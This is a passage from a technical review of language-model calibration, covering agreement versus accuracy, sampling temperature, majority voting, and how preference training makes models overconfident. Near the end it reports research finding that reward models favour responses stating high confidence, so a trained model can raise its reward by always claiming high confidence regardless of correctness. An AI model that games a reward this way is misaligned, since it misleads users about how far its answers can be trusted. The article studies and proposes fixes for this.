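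Ding reports twelve combinations of model, prompt and question set. In all of them, mean agreement exceeded the accuracy of the majority answer, by 16 to 41 points. The figures here cover four of the six model and prompt groups, with agreement first and accuracy second.

| Model and prompt | GPQA Diamond | Signed gap | AIME | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76%, 40% | +36 | 39%, 23% | +16 |
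| GPT-4.1 mini | 80%, 52% | +28 | 58%, 36% | +22 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, chain of thought | 79%, 58% | +21 | 61%, 44% | +17 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89%, 48% | +41 | 46%, 17% | +29 |

On GPQA Diamond, ECE is nearly equal to the signed gap. For GPT-4.1 both are 41 points, so nearly all of its calibration error is overconfidence.

Chain of thought narrowed the gap between agreement and accuracy for GPT-4.1 mini but did not close it. Accuracy rose by 6 to 8 points, while agreement hardly changed. This fits the Apple result for instruction-tuned models that reason about competition mathematics. Ding used no questions as easy as those in GSM8K, so the test has no bearing on the underconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues found there.

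The full GPT-4.1 had the largest gap on both question sets. When Ding compared it with mini on the same GPQA Diamond questions, the full model's answers to the same question agreed more often (89% against 82%) but were slightly less accurate (48% against 52%). The participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions, which could have affected the comparison, so Ding repeated it on 48 questions with fixed versions and one prompt. Agreement was again 89% for the full model and 82% for mini, and both models got 48% right.

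Ding shuffled the answer options on GPQA Diamond and found that part of the agreement came from the options' position rather than their content. A model that tends to choose the same position will repeat its answer whether or not that answer is right. The Apple experiment avoided this problem by using open-ended questions, so the sizes of the gaps in the two studies aren't directly comparable.

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested two small instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, on the same 198 questions, using chain of thought and collecting at least 64 replies per question from each model. On the questions where a model's replies agreed most, Qwen's most common answer was right 52.5% of the time and Llama's only 28.6%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so even Llama's strongest agreement barely indicated a right answer. Llama was more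 accurate on the questions where its replies agreed least. The exact percentages are uncertain because these groups are small. In the 151 questions that Bahuguna held back to confirm the result, the group with the most agreement had 43 questions for Qwen and 21 for Llama.

The Apple experiment also included a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In that experiment, instruction-tuned models were underconfident on GSM8K when they used chain of thought. If Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct followed that pattern, it is underconfident on school mathematics and overconfident on graduate science.

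In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) looked only at wrong answers. Althoubi collected 74,944 replies on five benchmarks, switching each model's reasoning mode on or off without changing its weights. In all ten comparisons, two independently drawn wrong answers were more likely to match when reasoning was on. On open-ended questions, reasoning also reduced the number of different answers to 43–65% of the number without it.

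This pushes confidence measured by answer frequency toward overconfidence on the questions a model gets wrong. If ten replies are all wrong, the confidence is 20% when no more than two match, but 80% when eight match. The net effect is still unclear, because reasoning can also make more answers right. But the underconfidence of base models with chain of thought may not carry over to models trained to reason.

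Ding and Bahuguna tested only post-trained models. Their results support the claim that instruction-tuned models are overconfident on hard questions, but the Apple experiment remains the main evidence on base models.

### The sampling temperature

Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities before it chooses each token. At temperature T, a token with probability pᵢ gets the new probability

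$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay as they are. Suppose a model then gives "Paris" 60% and "Rome" 40%, and each answer is one token. At a temperature of 0.5, "Paris" rises to 69%, and at 2 it falls to 55%. "Paris" is still the most common answer at all three temperatures, so confidence changes but accuracy doesn't.

Raising the temperature can turn overconfidence into underconfidence when confidence is measured by agreement among replies. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a study of models that answer forecasting questions, agreement fell from 66% to 30% as the temperature rose from 0.2 to 2.0. The accuracy of individual replies stayed near 37% up to a temperature of about 1.6, then dropped to 33%. Agreement was therefore 29 points above accuracy at the lowest temperature and 3 points below it at the highest. The most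 common answer may be somewhat more accurate than individual replies, in which case agreement would fall below accuracy at a lower temperature.

Ding sampled at a temperature of 1, as did Nakkiran and colleagues, so their findings of overconfidence or underconfidence apply to the models' unaltered probabilities. Bahuguna used 0.7, which tends to raise agreement among sampled answers and may account for some of the overconfidence in those results. Lamb and colleagues criticize fixing a temperature by rule of thumb when measuring this kind of confidence.

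### Limits of the Apple experiment

The directions in the table apply only to answer frequency. Nakkiran and colleagues didn't test stated confidence, and they note that it may behave differently.

The models are all open and date from 2025 or earlier. Few were trained to write long chains of thought, so the two chain-of-thought rows mostly describe models that reasoned because of the prompt. The commercial reasoning models that many people now use could be more or less confident relative to their accuracy.

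The four datasets also cover only a small sample of possible questions. Nakkiran and colleagues expect even base models to be miscalibrated on some other datasets, such as TruthfulQA, which collects questions about common misconceptions. A model trained on human text may repeat a popular mistake in nearly every reply, so its answer frequency would be high on the questions it gets wrong.

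## Why are base models calibrated when they answer at once, but underconfident when they reason first?

Nakkiran and colleagues trace the calibration of base models to the penalty that developers minimize during training. Correcting confidence that is consistently too high or too low would lower this penalty, so training should make the correction whenever it is easy to learn. That requires the model to predict the distribution of its answers before writing any. Base models can usually do this for short answers, but not for answers that depend on a long calculation. This explains why reasoning can disrupt calibration, but not why it leaves base models underconfident. The underconfidence has to do with voting, because when confidence is measured by answer frequency, the model is scored on its most common answer.

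### Why miscalibration raises the loss

Developers train a base model to minimize cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual text. For a question x and an answer y with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, it is

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}) = -\log p(y \mid x).$$

Cross-entropy is a proper loss, like the Brier score. It is summed over individual tokens, but the total depends only on the probability of the whole answer.

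Suppose a base model has a large group of questions on which it gives its top answer a probability of 70%, and that answer is right 60% of the time. The model could lower the top answer's probability to 60%, in all its wordings, and share the freed probability among its other answers in proportion. Where the top answer is right, the probability of the correct text falls to 6/7 of what it was, which raises the loss by 0.154 (using natural logarithms). Where it is wrong, the probability of the correct text rises by a third, which lowers the loss by 0.288. The correction therefore reduces the average loss by 0.4 × 0.288 − 0.6 × 0.154 = 0.023.

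The same reasoning works at any level of confidence. If the model slightly raises the log-odds of its top answer, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability it gives that answer, the loss changes at a rate equal to the signed error Δₚ from the calibration plot, which is p minus the accuracy at that confidence. Lowering confidence therefore reduces the loss when the model is overconfident, and raising it reduces the loss when the model is underconfident. When the rate is zero, no shift of any size helps, because the loss is convex in the log-odds. A model is therefore perfectly calibrated exactly when no such shift, at any confidence level, can lower its loss.

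Small calibration errors raise the loss very little. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, for cross-entropy, correcting a calibration error can reduce the loss by at least twice the square of the error. For an error of 10 percentage points, that is at least 0.02, close to the 0.023 in the example. If the model had 62% confidence and 60% accuracy, the reduction would be less than 0.001. So there is reason to expect small calibration errors in base models, but not perfect calibration.

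*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model is approximately calibrated if no simple adjustment of its outputs would reduce its proper loss by much. This condition is weaker than the one in the usual explanation, which says that proper losses produce calibration because the best possible predictor gives the true probabilities. Real networks almost certainly can't represent that predictor.

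### What the correction requires of a language model

No single output of a language model gives its confidence in "Paris". The model only sets probabilities for the next token, so it has to lower its confidence in Paris by changing those. Nakkiran and colleagues work out the change each token needs:

$$\text{new probability} \propto \text{old probability} \times \bigl(1 + (r - 1)\,g\bigr).$$

Here r is the factor by which the correction multiplies the odds of the top answer, and g is the chance that the reply will end in the top answer if this token comes next. Lowering the top answer's probability from 70% to 60% lowers its odds from 7:3 to 3:2, so r is 0.643. The following figures are invented.

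| First token | Old probability | Chance of ending in "Paris" | Multiplier | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.40 | 1 | 0.643 | 0.343 |
| "The" | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.786 | 0.524 |
| "Rome" | 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 0.133 |

After "The", the same rule lowers the chance of Paris from 0.60 to 0.49. The total probability of Paris is then 0.343 + 0.524 × 0.49, or 60%.

To make this correction, the model has to predict two things about its own behavior: its overall confidence of 70%, which determines which correction applies, and the chances in the third column. It doesn't need to know whether Paris is the right answer, because the correction would be the same if its top answer were Rome.

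### Which steps are proved

A model is calibrated if and only if no useful correction exists. This is fully proved for any model and any way of grouping replies by meaning. The rest of the argument is a conjecture with partial support.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if a model can compute its chances of ending in the top answer, a small circuit on top of the network can carry out the correction. The proof doesn't show that training would find this circuit.

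They also assume that training has made every improvement that is easy to learn. Błasiok and colleagues call this kind of condition "plausibly satisfied" by well-trained networks, but this is not a proof. Related theorems cover simpler cases. *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025), for example, concerns models that output a single probability and are trained with a penalty on large weights. The assumption seems modest to me for one about neural networks, because it doesn't require the model to be close to the best possible one.

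Many image classifiers also train on cross-entropy, yet some are severely overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this difference from language models to when training stops. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises. Developers of image classifiers care about accuracy, which can keep improving while the loss on new images gets worse. The equivalence depends on the loss on new data, so it gives no reason to expect calibration from a classifier trained past the point where that loss is lowest.

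The theory also covers only a model's confidence in its most common answer. A model can calibrate that with one correction for each level of confidence, but it would need a separate correction for every possible distribution of answers to calibrate all their probabilities together. Nakkiran and colleagues think that is too much to learn, so a base model could have reliable confidence in its most common answer and still be wrong about how likely its other answers are.

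### Testing whether a model can predict its own answers

To test the condition, Nakkiran and colleagues measured how easily a model learns to predict the spread of its own answers. They had five Qwen2.5 base models, with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, answer GSM8K questions in all three styles, which gave 15 cases.

In each case, they sampled 50 replies per question and kept only the final answers. They then trained a LoRA adapter (a small set of extra weights added to the model, whose original weights stay fixed) to give those answers straight from the question. For chain of thought, the adapter had to skip the reasoning and produce the number that the reasoning would have reached. Correctness played no part in the training, so an adapter that reproduced all the model's mistakes at the right rate would get a perfect score.

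The researchers scored the adapters on 2,000 questions held back from training. If q(b) is the share of the model's replies that end in answer b, and s(b) is the probability that the adapter gives to b, the score for one question is

$$\sum_b q(b)\,\log\frac{q(b)}{s(b)}.$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match. Suppose the model answers "72" in 60% of its replies and "96" in the other 40%. An adapter that assigns those same probabilities scores zero, while one that assigns 30% to "72", 10% to "96" and the rest to other numbers scores 0.97.

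When the adapter predicted the model's answers well, the model's calibration error was also small. Predictions were poor and calibration errors were large in the chain-of-thought cases, and when the smallest model answered in full sentences.

We would expect this from the theory, but the evidence is only 15 cases from one model family and one question set. Most of the poor predictions also come from chain of thought, which changes many other things about a reply that could affect calibration. The smallest model's full-sentence answers are therefore more informative, because they were hard to predict and poorly calibrated even though the model wasn't reasoning. The theory can account for this exception to the rule that base models are calibrated when they answer directly.

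The adapters also test a simplified version of the condition. They predict only from the question, before the first token, while the theorem about the small circuit requires predictions at every point in the reply. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that the start is probably the hardest point to predict from.

### Why chain of thought breaks the condition

When a model answers "What is the capital of France?" directly, the first few tokens almost settle the answer. In a word problem about how many clips Natalia sold, the chain of thought might start with "Natalia sold" whether it ends in 72 or 96, so its first few tokens carry almost no information about the final answer. To correct its confidence, the model would have to identify, at each later step, which continuations lead to its most common answer. On a hard problem, it can't do that without working through the problem.

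Nakkiran and colleagues' intuitive explanation is that reasoning breaks calibration because a model can't predict its final answer until it has finished the reply. They note that this is also why reasoning is useful. If a model could predict the result of its calculation from the question alone, there would be little need to write the calculation out.

The equivalence is proved for every model, so a miscalibrated base model must be missing a correction that would lower its loss on those questions. For example, if a base model's top answer has a probability of 60% and is right 98% of the time, raising the probability to 98% would reduce the loss by 0.42. That is almost twenty times the gain in the earlier example, where the model was 70% confident and 60% right. If the theory is correct, training achieves the small gain but not the large one because only the small one is easy to learn.

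None of this determines the direction of the error, because a model that can't predict its own answers could be either overconfident or underconfident.

### Why the error is underconfidence

When base models reason on GSM8K, their most common answer is nearly always right but appears in only a weak plurality of the replies. Nakkiran and colleagues note that this counts as underconfidence because they score the most common answer. That answer can be right much more often than the individual replies are.

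Suppose each reply has a 60% chance of giving the right answer and a 40% chance of giving the same wrong answer. A confidence of 60% is then accurate for a single reply. In a vote of 50 replies, the right answer gets an outright majority 90% of the time, and wins 92% of the time if a coin toss settles ties. The confidence is still about 60%, so the model looks underconfident by about 32 points.

The vote is even more reliable if the wrong replies scatter over many answers. But if a wrong answer has the probability of 0.6, the same confidence is far too high.

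| Probabilities in one reply | Mean confidence | Single reply right | Vote of 50 right | Signed gap of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer 0.6, one wrong answer 0.4 | 60.5% | 60% | 92.2% | −31.7 |
| Right answer 0.6, ten wrong answers 0.04 each | 60.0% | 60% | nearly 100% | −40.0 |
| Wrong answer 0.6, right answer 0.4 | 60.5% | 40% | 7.8% | +52.7 |

Voting therefore exaggerates whatever tendency the replies already have, turning a 60% chance of being right into 92% and a 40% chance into 8%. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* that this kind of confidence measures agreement, not correctness. A model can give the same wrong answer in every reply.

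The extra half point of confidence in two of the rows comes from what Wang and colleagues call the winner's curse. The most common answer in a finite set of replies often wins partly by chance, so its share of the replies slightly overstates its probability. With two equally likely answers and 50 replies, the winner's average share would be about 56%, though its probability is 50%. Wang and colleagues avoid this by choosing the answer with one set of replies and measuring its frequency in another. The winner's curse raises confidence, so it can't cause the underconfidence on GSM8K.

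Voting can't be the whole explanation either, since Nakkiran and colleagues used the same vote for direct answers and found base models calibrated. The difference must be in how often the top answer is right. Among questions where the top answer gets about 60% of the replies, a calibrated model is right on about 60%, because its overconfidence on the questions it gets wrong offsets its underconfidence on the ones it gets right. A model that is right on nearly all of these questions is underconfident.

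When a base model answers directly, its answers vary mostly because of what it doesn't know, and its best guess is sometimes wrong. When it reasons first, its answers can also vary because it slips in a calculation that it usually gets right. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. All five are right in 59% of the chains. Slips at different steps tend to lead to different wrong numbers, so the right answer is almost always the most common one, even though only about 59% of the replies give it. This is an interpretation, because the experiment didn't count slips, but it fits the weak pluralities on GSM8K.

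The right answer can win a vote without a majority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that 30% of replies can be enough if the wrong ones are diverse enough. If the other 70% were split evenly among seven wrong answers, a vote of 50 replies would be right about 94% of the time. The guide also reports that on GSM8K, Google's older model PaLM-540B got 56.5% of questions right with a single chain of thought and 74.4% with a vote of 40.

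More samples make a vote more accurate only if the right answer is the most common, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* goes too far when it describes accuracy as always improving with more samples. When a wrong answer is the most common, more samples make the vote more likely to choose it. Bahuguna calls this backfire and defines it as a vote among 64 replies having lower expected accuracy than a single reply. It happened on most of the hard science problems in that study. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) compared a vote with a single reply across five levels of question difficulty. Voting helped on easy questions and was neutral or harmful on hard ones, with the largest losses in the hardest groups.

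### Why instruction-tuned models differ between the two math datasets

Nakkiran and colleagues don't explain why instruction-tuned models that reason are underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. The voting calculation suggests that the difference may come from how often the most common answer is right. On school problems it is nearly always right, so even fairly strong agreement is lower than its accuracy. On competition problems the most common answer is wrong more often, so the same level of agreement is higher than its accuracy.

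Difficulty can't be the only cause, because base models that reason are underconfident on both datasets. How much a model's replies agree with each other also matters. Suppose the most common answer to a set of competition problems is right 60% of the time for both a base model and its instruction-tuned version. If that answer makes up an average of 40% of the base model's replies and 75% of the tuned model's, the base model is underconfident by 20 points and the tuned model is overconfident by 15. Post-training could therefore explain the split if it raises agreement above the accuracy of the most common answer.

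About 16% of the problems in OpenMathInstruct-2 derive from GSM8K. If tuned models are underconfident on those problems as well, the overall figures understate how overconfident the models are on the competition problems. Plotting the two groups separately would be a simple check on the whole interpretation. If it is right, the curve for the GSM8K problems should be above the diagonal and the curve for the rest below it.

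### Where base models may not be calibrated

The loss argument strictly applies only to questions like those in the training text. No base model trains only on trivia or school mathematics, so Nakkiran and colleagues assume that the training text is varied enough for the model to behave as if it had trained on each test set. The model must also be able to distinguish between kinds of questions. Otherwise it could be overconfident on trivia and underconfident on mathematics, with the two errors canceling out over the whole training text. This is probably not a problem for their four datasets, which are easy to tell apart.

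TruthfulQA doesn't meet this requirement because its questions target popular misconceptions. If 80% of the web pages that answer a question repeat a mistake, a model that assigns the mistake a probability of 80% matches those pages, and lowering that probability would raise its loss on them. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that miscalibration on TruthfulQA would therefore be consistent with their theory, but they didn't test whether models are miscalibrated on it.

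That exemption makes the theory harder to refute, because anyone could explain away a bad result on a new dataset by calling the data unusual. The adapter probe wouldn't resolve this, because a model can easily predict that it will repeat a popular mistake, and the probe would then wrongly suggest good calibration. Researchers would need an independent way to decide, before the test, whether a dataset resembles the training text.

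The training text could also partly explain why base models are underconfident when they reason. Worked solutions on the web contain mistakes, and a model that imitates them closely will make mistakes too. Its spread of answers could then be about right for web text but too wide for GSM8K, where the reference answers are meant to be correct. This is compatible with Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation, and their experiments don't distinguish between the two.

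One study seems at first to report a severely overconfident base model on direct answers. Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025), in *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, asked seven models to classify sentences from medical abstracts. Each sentence described a direct causal relation, a conditional one, a correlation or no relation at all. Confidence was the highest probability that the model gave to any of the four options. A model listed as "qwen-7b-base" gave most of its answers a confidence above 95% but was right only 32.8% of the time, with an ECE of 0.493. (Its mean confidence must have been lower than 95%, because the signed gap can't exceed the ECE. The most it could have been is about 82%.)

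Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues describe this model as instruction-tuned, despite its name, but don't identify the exact version they used. If it was instruction-tuned, its overconfidence is not an exception. Its calibration error is closer to those of the study's two instruction-tuned Dolly models than to those of the confirmed base models. If it was a base model, its overconfidence would be a serious exception, though the unusual task may have caused it. Without knowing the exact version, we can't count the result for or against the theory.

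The confirmed base models in the study were three sizes of Pythia and one of GPT-J, with ECEs between 0.067 and 0.151. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues describe them as appropriately uncertain. Their confidence was mostly 30–35% and their accuracy ranged from 17.5% to 25.1%, so they were slightly overconfident. But this is weak support for the theory. A model that can't do a four-option task and spreads its probability almost evenly will have a confidence just above 25% and an accuracy near 25%, so it will look fairly well calibrated whether or not it has learned anything about its own errors in training.

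## Why does post-training make models overconfident?

Post-training makes models overconfident partly because it changes the training goal. A base model lowers its loss by matching how often each answer is right. In preference training and reinforcement learning, a model can raise its score by giving its best answer every time, so its confidence rises even if its accuracy doesn't. The confidence a model states also rises because reward models tend to give higher scores to responses that report high confidence, and because chat models report more confidence in an answer when the transcript shows it as their own.

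Researchers first noticed the problem on multiple-choice questions. Nakkiran and colleagues credit two early reports with showing it, the 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues and OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI published calibration plots of GPT-4 before and after post-training, and the model was clearly better calibrated before. The plots don't show which stage of post-training made calibration worse.

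### What each stage rewards

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same cross-entropy loss used to train a base model. Preference training follows. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model, a network that scores responses, on pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. They then adjust the language model so that its responses get higher scores, typically with an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization). A newer method, DPO (direct preference optimization), trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

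Suppose a model answers a group of questions with A in 60% of its replies and B in 40%, and those are also the chances that each answer is right. Cross-entropy loss is lowest at exactly that split. But if developers give one point for each right answer, the split earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points on average, while answering A every time earns 0.60. Training for reward therefore pushes the answer frequency of A toward 100%, though A is still right only 60% of the time. (Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which limits the effect.)

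Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models from one lineage: the base model Mistral-7B, a version with supervised fine-tuning only, and a version with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits their theory, which predicts calibration for models trained with cross-entropy, including in supervised fine-tuning, but makes no such prediction for DPO.

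The result points to preference training as the main cause, but it comes from one base model and one DPO run. The DPO version also had more total training than the other two.

### Does supervised fine-tuning already cause overconfidence?

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, conclude instead that supervised instruction tuning is enough to damage calibration. They plot several released models with and without instruction tuning on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and the tuned versions are visibly overconfident. But companies often apply preference training before they release a chat model, so these plots can't isolate the effect of the supervised stage.

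Their own training runs are better evidence. They fine-tuned three base models on three sets of example replies, with no preference training afterwards. They trained each combination once with ordinary cross-entropy and once with label smoothing, a change to the loss that discourages very high probabilities. The table gives ECE on MMLU, without smoothing and then with it.

| Model | Alpaca | Tulu 3 | OpenHermes |
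|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.134, 0.094 | 0.096, 0.028 | 0.071, 0.014 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.113, 0.073 | 0.050, 0.012 | 0.038, 0.016 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.343, 0.125 | 0.341, 0.020 | 0.353, 0.016 |

ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but smoothing limits confidence, so the lower ECE in every cell of the results table suggests that most of the error was overconfidence. The table omits the models before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much of the error fine-tuning added.

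The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the supervised model was better calibrated than the DPO model, but supervised fine-tuning could still have harmed calibration somewhat. Calibration also depends heavily on the examples used for fine-tuning. Mistral-7B had an ECE of 0.134 after training on one set and 0.071 after training on another. The supervised Mistral in the Apple comparison comes from a separate project with its own training data, which may have harmed calibration less.

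The base model matters too. On the Tulu 3 examples, Gemma 2 2B finished with almost seven times the error of Llama 3 8B. A test of a single lineage, such as the Apple comparison, could not reveal such a difference.

Another likely reason is how the researchers measured confidence. Huang and colleagues used the probabilities of the options in multiple-choice questions, while Nakkiran and colleagues asked open questions and measured the share of 50 replies that agreed. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) notes in its discussion of earlier research that chat models tend to open with words such as "Sure" or "Certainly", and that their first-token probabilities match their accuracy poorly. A model could therefore be overconfident about the letter "B" in a multiple-choice question without repeating the same answer too often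 when asked an open one.

Researchers could fairly easily find out how much each difference contributes. They could test the three fine-tuned Mistral models on open questions with repeated sampling, and test the three Mistral models from the Apple comparison on MMLU.

The theory behind the Apple result doesn't rule out damage from supervised fine-tuning either. A proper loss favors calibration on questions like those in the training data, and a set of chat examples is much narrower than the text used to train a base model. Huang and colleagues center their explanation on this difference, treating MMLU as unlike the fine-tuning data. They cite a theorem that gives an upper limit on calibration error for unfamiliar questions. The limit rises as the network's internal features become more redundant, and earlier research found that fine-tuning makes features less diverse. However, a higher limit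 doesn't show that more error will occur, or that the error will be overconfidence.

Overfitting could also explain some of the overconfidence. Each request in a fine-tuning set usually comes with one example reply, and developers may go through the set several times. The model can keep lowering its loss on those examples by giving each reply more probability, even after this stops helping on new requests. Image classifiers become overconfident in the same way when developers train them for too long. This explanation is a conjecture, since neither study compares models at different points in fine-tuning.

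### What label smoothing changes

In ordinary fine-tuning, the target for each position in the text is a probability of 1 for the token in the example and 0 for every other token. Label smoothing mixes this target with an even spread over the whole vocabulary. If the vocabulary has K tokens and the smoothing rate is β, the target for token k is

$$(1-\beta)\,\mathbf{1}[k = \text{example token}] + \frac{\beta}{K}.$$

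Huang and colleagues used a rate of 0.1. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so the target is just over 0.9 for the example token and about 0.0000004 for every other token. Raising the example token's probability from 0.90 to 0.99 now increases the loss on that example instead of lowering it.

Accuracy on MMLU hardly moved. The largest change in the nine comparisons was 1.1 percentage points, and it was an improvement. ECE also fell on two other multiple-choice tests, HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, in every comparison. (The HellaSwag figures for Mistral and Gemma after Alpaca training are identical in all six entries, which looks like a copying error, so the MMLU figures are safer to rely on.)

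Smoothing lowers a model's confidence whether or not it was overconfident to begin with, because the smoothed loss is no longer lowest at the true probabilities. If a token is certain in some context, the best possible model under this loss still gives it a probability of only about 90%. Smoothing works here because the fine-tuned models were too confident. Huang and colleagues note that it offers no specific benefit for an underconfident model.

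Smoothing also improved calibration less in the 3-billion and 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 than in the 8-billion one. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a limit on how far a small model can concentrate its probability. The last layer turns an internal vector into one score per token, and the size of those scores depends on the length of the vector. With a short vector and a very large vocabulary, the scores can't differ enough for one token to get nearly all the probability, so there is less overconfidence for smoothing to remove.

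Gemma 2 2B doesn't fit this pattern. It is small and has the largest vocabulary of the models tested, yet it had by far the largest calibration error. Huang and colleagues attribute this to Gemma's cap on the scores, which they say allows small models to become overconfident. That seems backwards, because a cap keeps scores from growing and so should make it harder for a single token to get all the probability.

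### How preference training concentrates probability

Supervised fine-tuning may do some of the damage, but preference training has a more direct route to overconfidence. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute it to preference collapse, in which a model favors the preferred response more strongly than people do. If y_w is the response that people preferred and y_l the one they rejected, collapse means that

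$$\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x) + \pi(y_l \mid x)} > P(\text{people prefer } y_w \text{ to } y_l),$$

where π is the probability that the model gives to a response to request x. For example, 70% of people might prefer one of two summaries, but the trained model might give it 97% of their combined probability.

The usual loss for preference pairs suggests why this happens. For a reward model, it is

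$$-\log \sigma(g), \qquad \sigma(g) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}},$$

where g is the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's score. DPO uses the same form, with a quantity computed from the language model's own probabilities in place of the scores. If ten people judged the same pair and split seven to three, the average loss would be lowest at σ(g) = 0.7, which matches their preferences. But if the pair appears once, with one winner, the loss keeps falling as g grows. It is 0.31 at a difference of 1, 0.05 at a difference of 3 and 0.007 at a difference of 5. Nothing in that one label shows that three people in ten would have chosen the other response.

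Xiao and colleagues argue that the same tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is correct. This can happen without any change in the answers. Suppose a base model gives its four options 55%, 25%, 12% and 8%. If post-training has the same effect as raising each probability to the third power and rescaling, the top option goes from 55% to 90%. The model is then 35 points more confident but no more accurate, because it still chooses the same letter.

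Their evidence includes a calibration plot showing significant overconfidence in a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained with DPO, and a comparison of ECE after each stage. They find the same problem across different models and preference methods. This establishes that preference-trained models are overconfident about answer letters. It is weaker evidence that collapse is the cause, because collapse was originally found in pairs of written responses, and extending it to answer letters is an inference.

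As a remedy, they fine-tuned the preference-trained model again on questions with known answers from a particular subject, such as medicine. This reduced ECE from 14.22–20.10% to 2.39–6.51%, depending on the model and preference method. Confidence fell a great deal on wrong answers and rose slightly on right ones.

Xiao and colleagues distinguish models that can become calibrated without losing accuracy from models whose accuracy is already above the highest level compatible with perfect calibration. Preference-trained models typically start below that level, but further fine-tuning for accuracy can take them past it. For models above it, the researchers add a term to the loss. They sort the training questions into groups by the model's confidence, compute its accuracy in each group and train its confidence toward that accuracy. For instance, if the answers with 80–90% confidence are right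 65% of the time, the new term pulls their confidence toward 65%.

We can't infer what caused the overconfidence from the success of this repair, because training a model on the correct answer letters, and in the second version on its own measured accuracy, should improve its calibration whether or not preference collapse caused the problem.

### Reward models and stated confidence

When a chat model writes "9 out of 10" after a wrong answer, that number is part of the text, so post-training can change it separately from the probability of the answer. Concentrated probability therefore doesn't directly explain the high rating. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for an explanation in the reward model.

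They began with two pairs of released models. In each pair, one model had only supervised fine-tuning and the other also had preference training, with PPO in one pair and DPO in the other. The models answered questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. The supervised models gave a fairly wide range of ratings, while the preference-trained models mostly gave high ones.

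Leng and colleagues then tested how such ratings affect reward models' scores. They took pairs of responses from RewardBench, each with one better response, and added a line stating a confidence. High ratings were random whole numbers from 7 to 10, and low ratings were from 0 to 3. When two copies of the same response differed only in this line, the reward models consistently gave the copy with the high rating a higher score, whether the response was good or bad. When the bad response had a high rating and the good response a low one, the reward models scored the bad response higher much more often than they did without ratings.

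A language model trained on those scores could get a higher reward by always reporting high confidence. But this direct effect can't be what made calibration worse in Leng and colleagues' standard PPO run, because none of its prompts asked for a confidence rating. They point out that the usual datasets for reward models rarely include such prompts either. The reward model had no ratings to score, so the effect must have been indirect. It may have given higher scores to assured wording, and the language model may then have carried that assurance over to numbers, but the experiment doesn't test whether this happened.

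They propose two changes to the training. In PPO-M, they fine-tune the reward model on four versions of each pair, so that a good response scores higher with a high rating and a bad response scores higher with a low one. In PPO-C, they leave the reward model alone and adjust its scores:

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5).$$

Here r̂ is the score of the response without its confidence line, r̄ is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If a response scores 0.4 above average, a stated confidence of 0.9 adds 0.32 to its reward and a stated confidence of 0.1 subtracts 0.32. If it scores 0.4 below average, the signs reverse.

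Neither change requires labeling answers as right or wrong, because both rely on the reward model's score instead. This saves labeling work, but a confident wrong answer still receives a bonus if the reward model scores it highly.

PPO-C has another weakness. The adjustment is linear in s, so the reward is highest at one end of the scale. The best rating is 1 if a response is likely to score above average and 0 if it is likely to score below average. A response with a 70% chance of being right should get a rating of 0.7, but the formula never makes 0.7 the best choice, whereas a proper loss such as the Brier score does.

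Leng and colleagues tested both methods on Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B with six sets of questions. Standard PPO generally raised accuracy compared with the supervised model, but it increased ECE and lowered AUROC, meaning that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well. PPO-M and PPO-C both gave a lower ECE and a higher AUROC than standard PPO, with similar or better accuracy. On GSM8K, PPO-M lowered the ECE of Llama 3 8B by 6.44 points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. A version of the method for DPO also reduced ECE.

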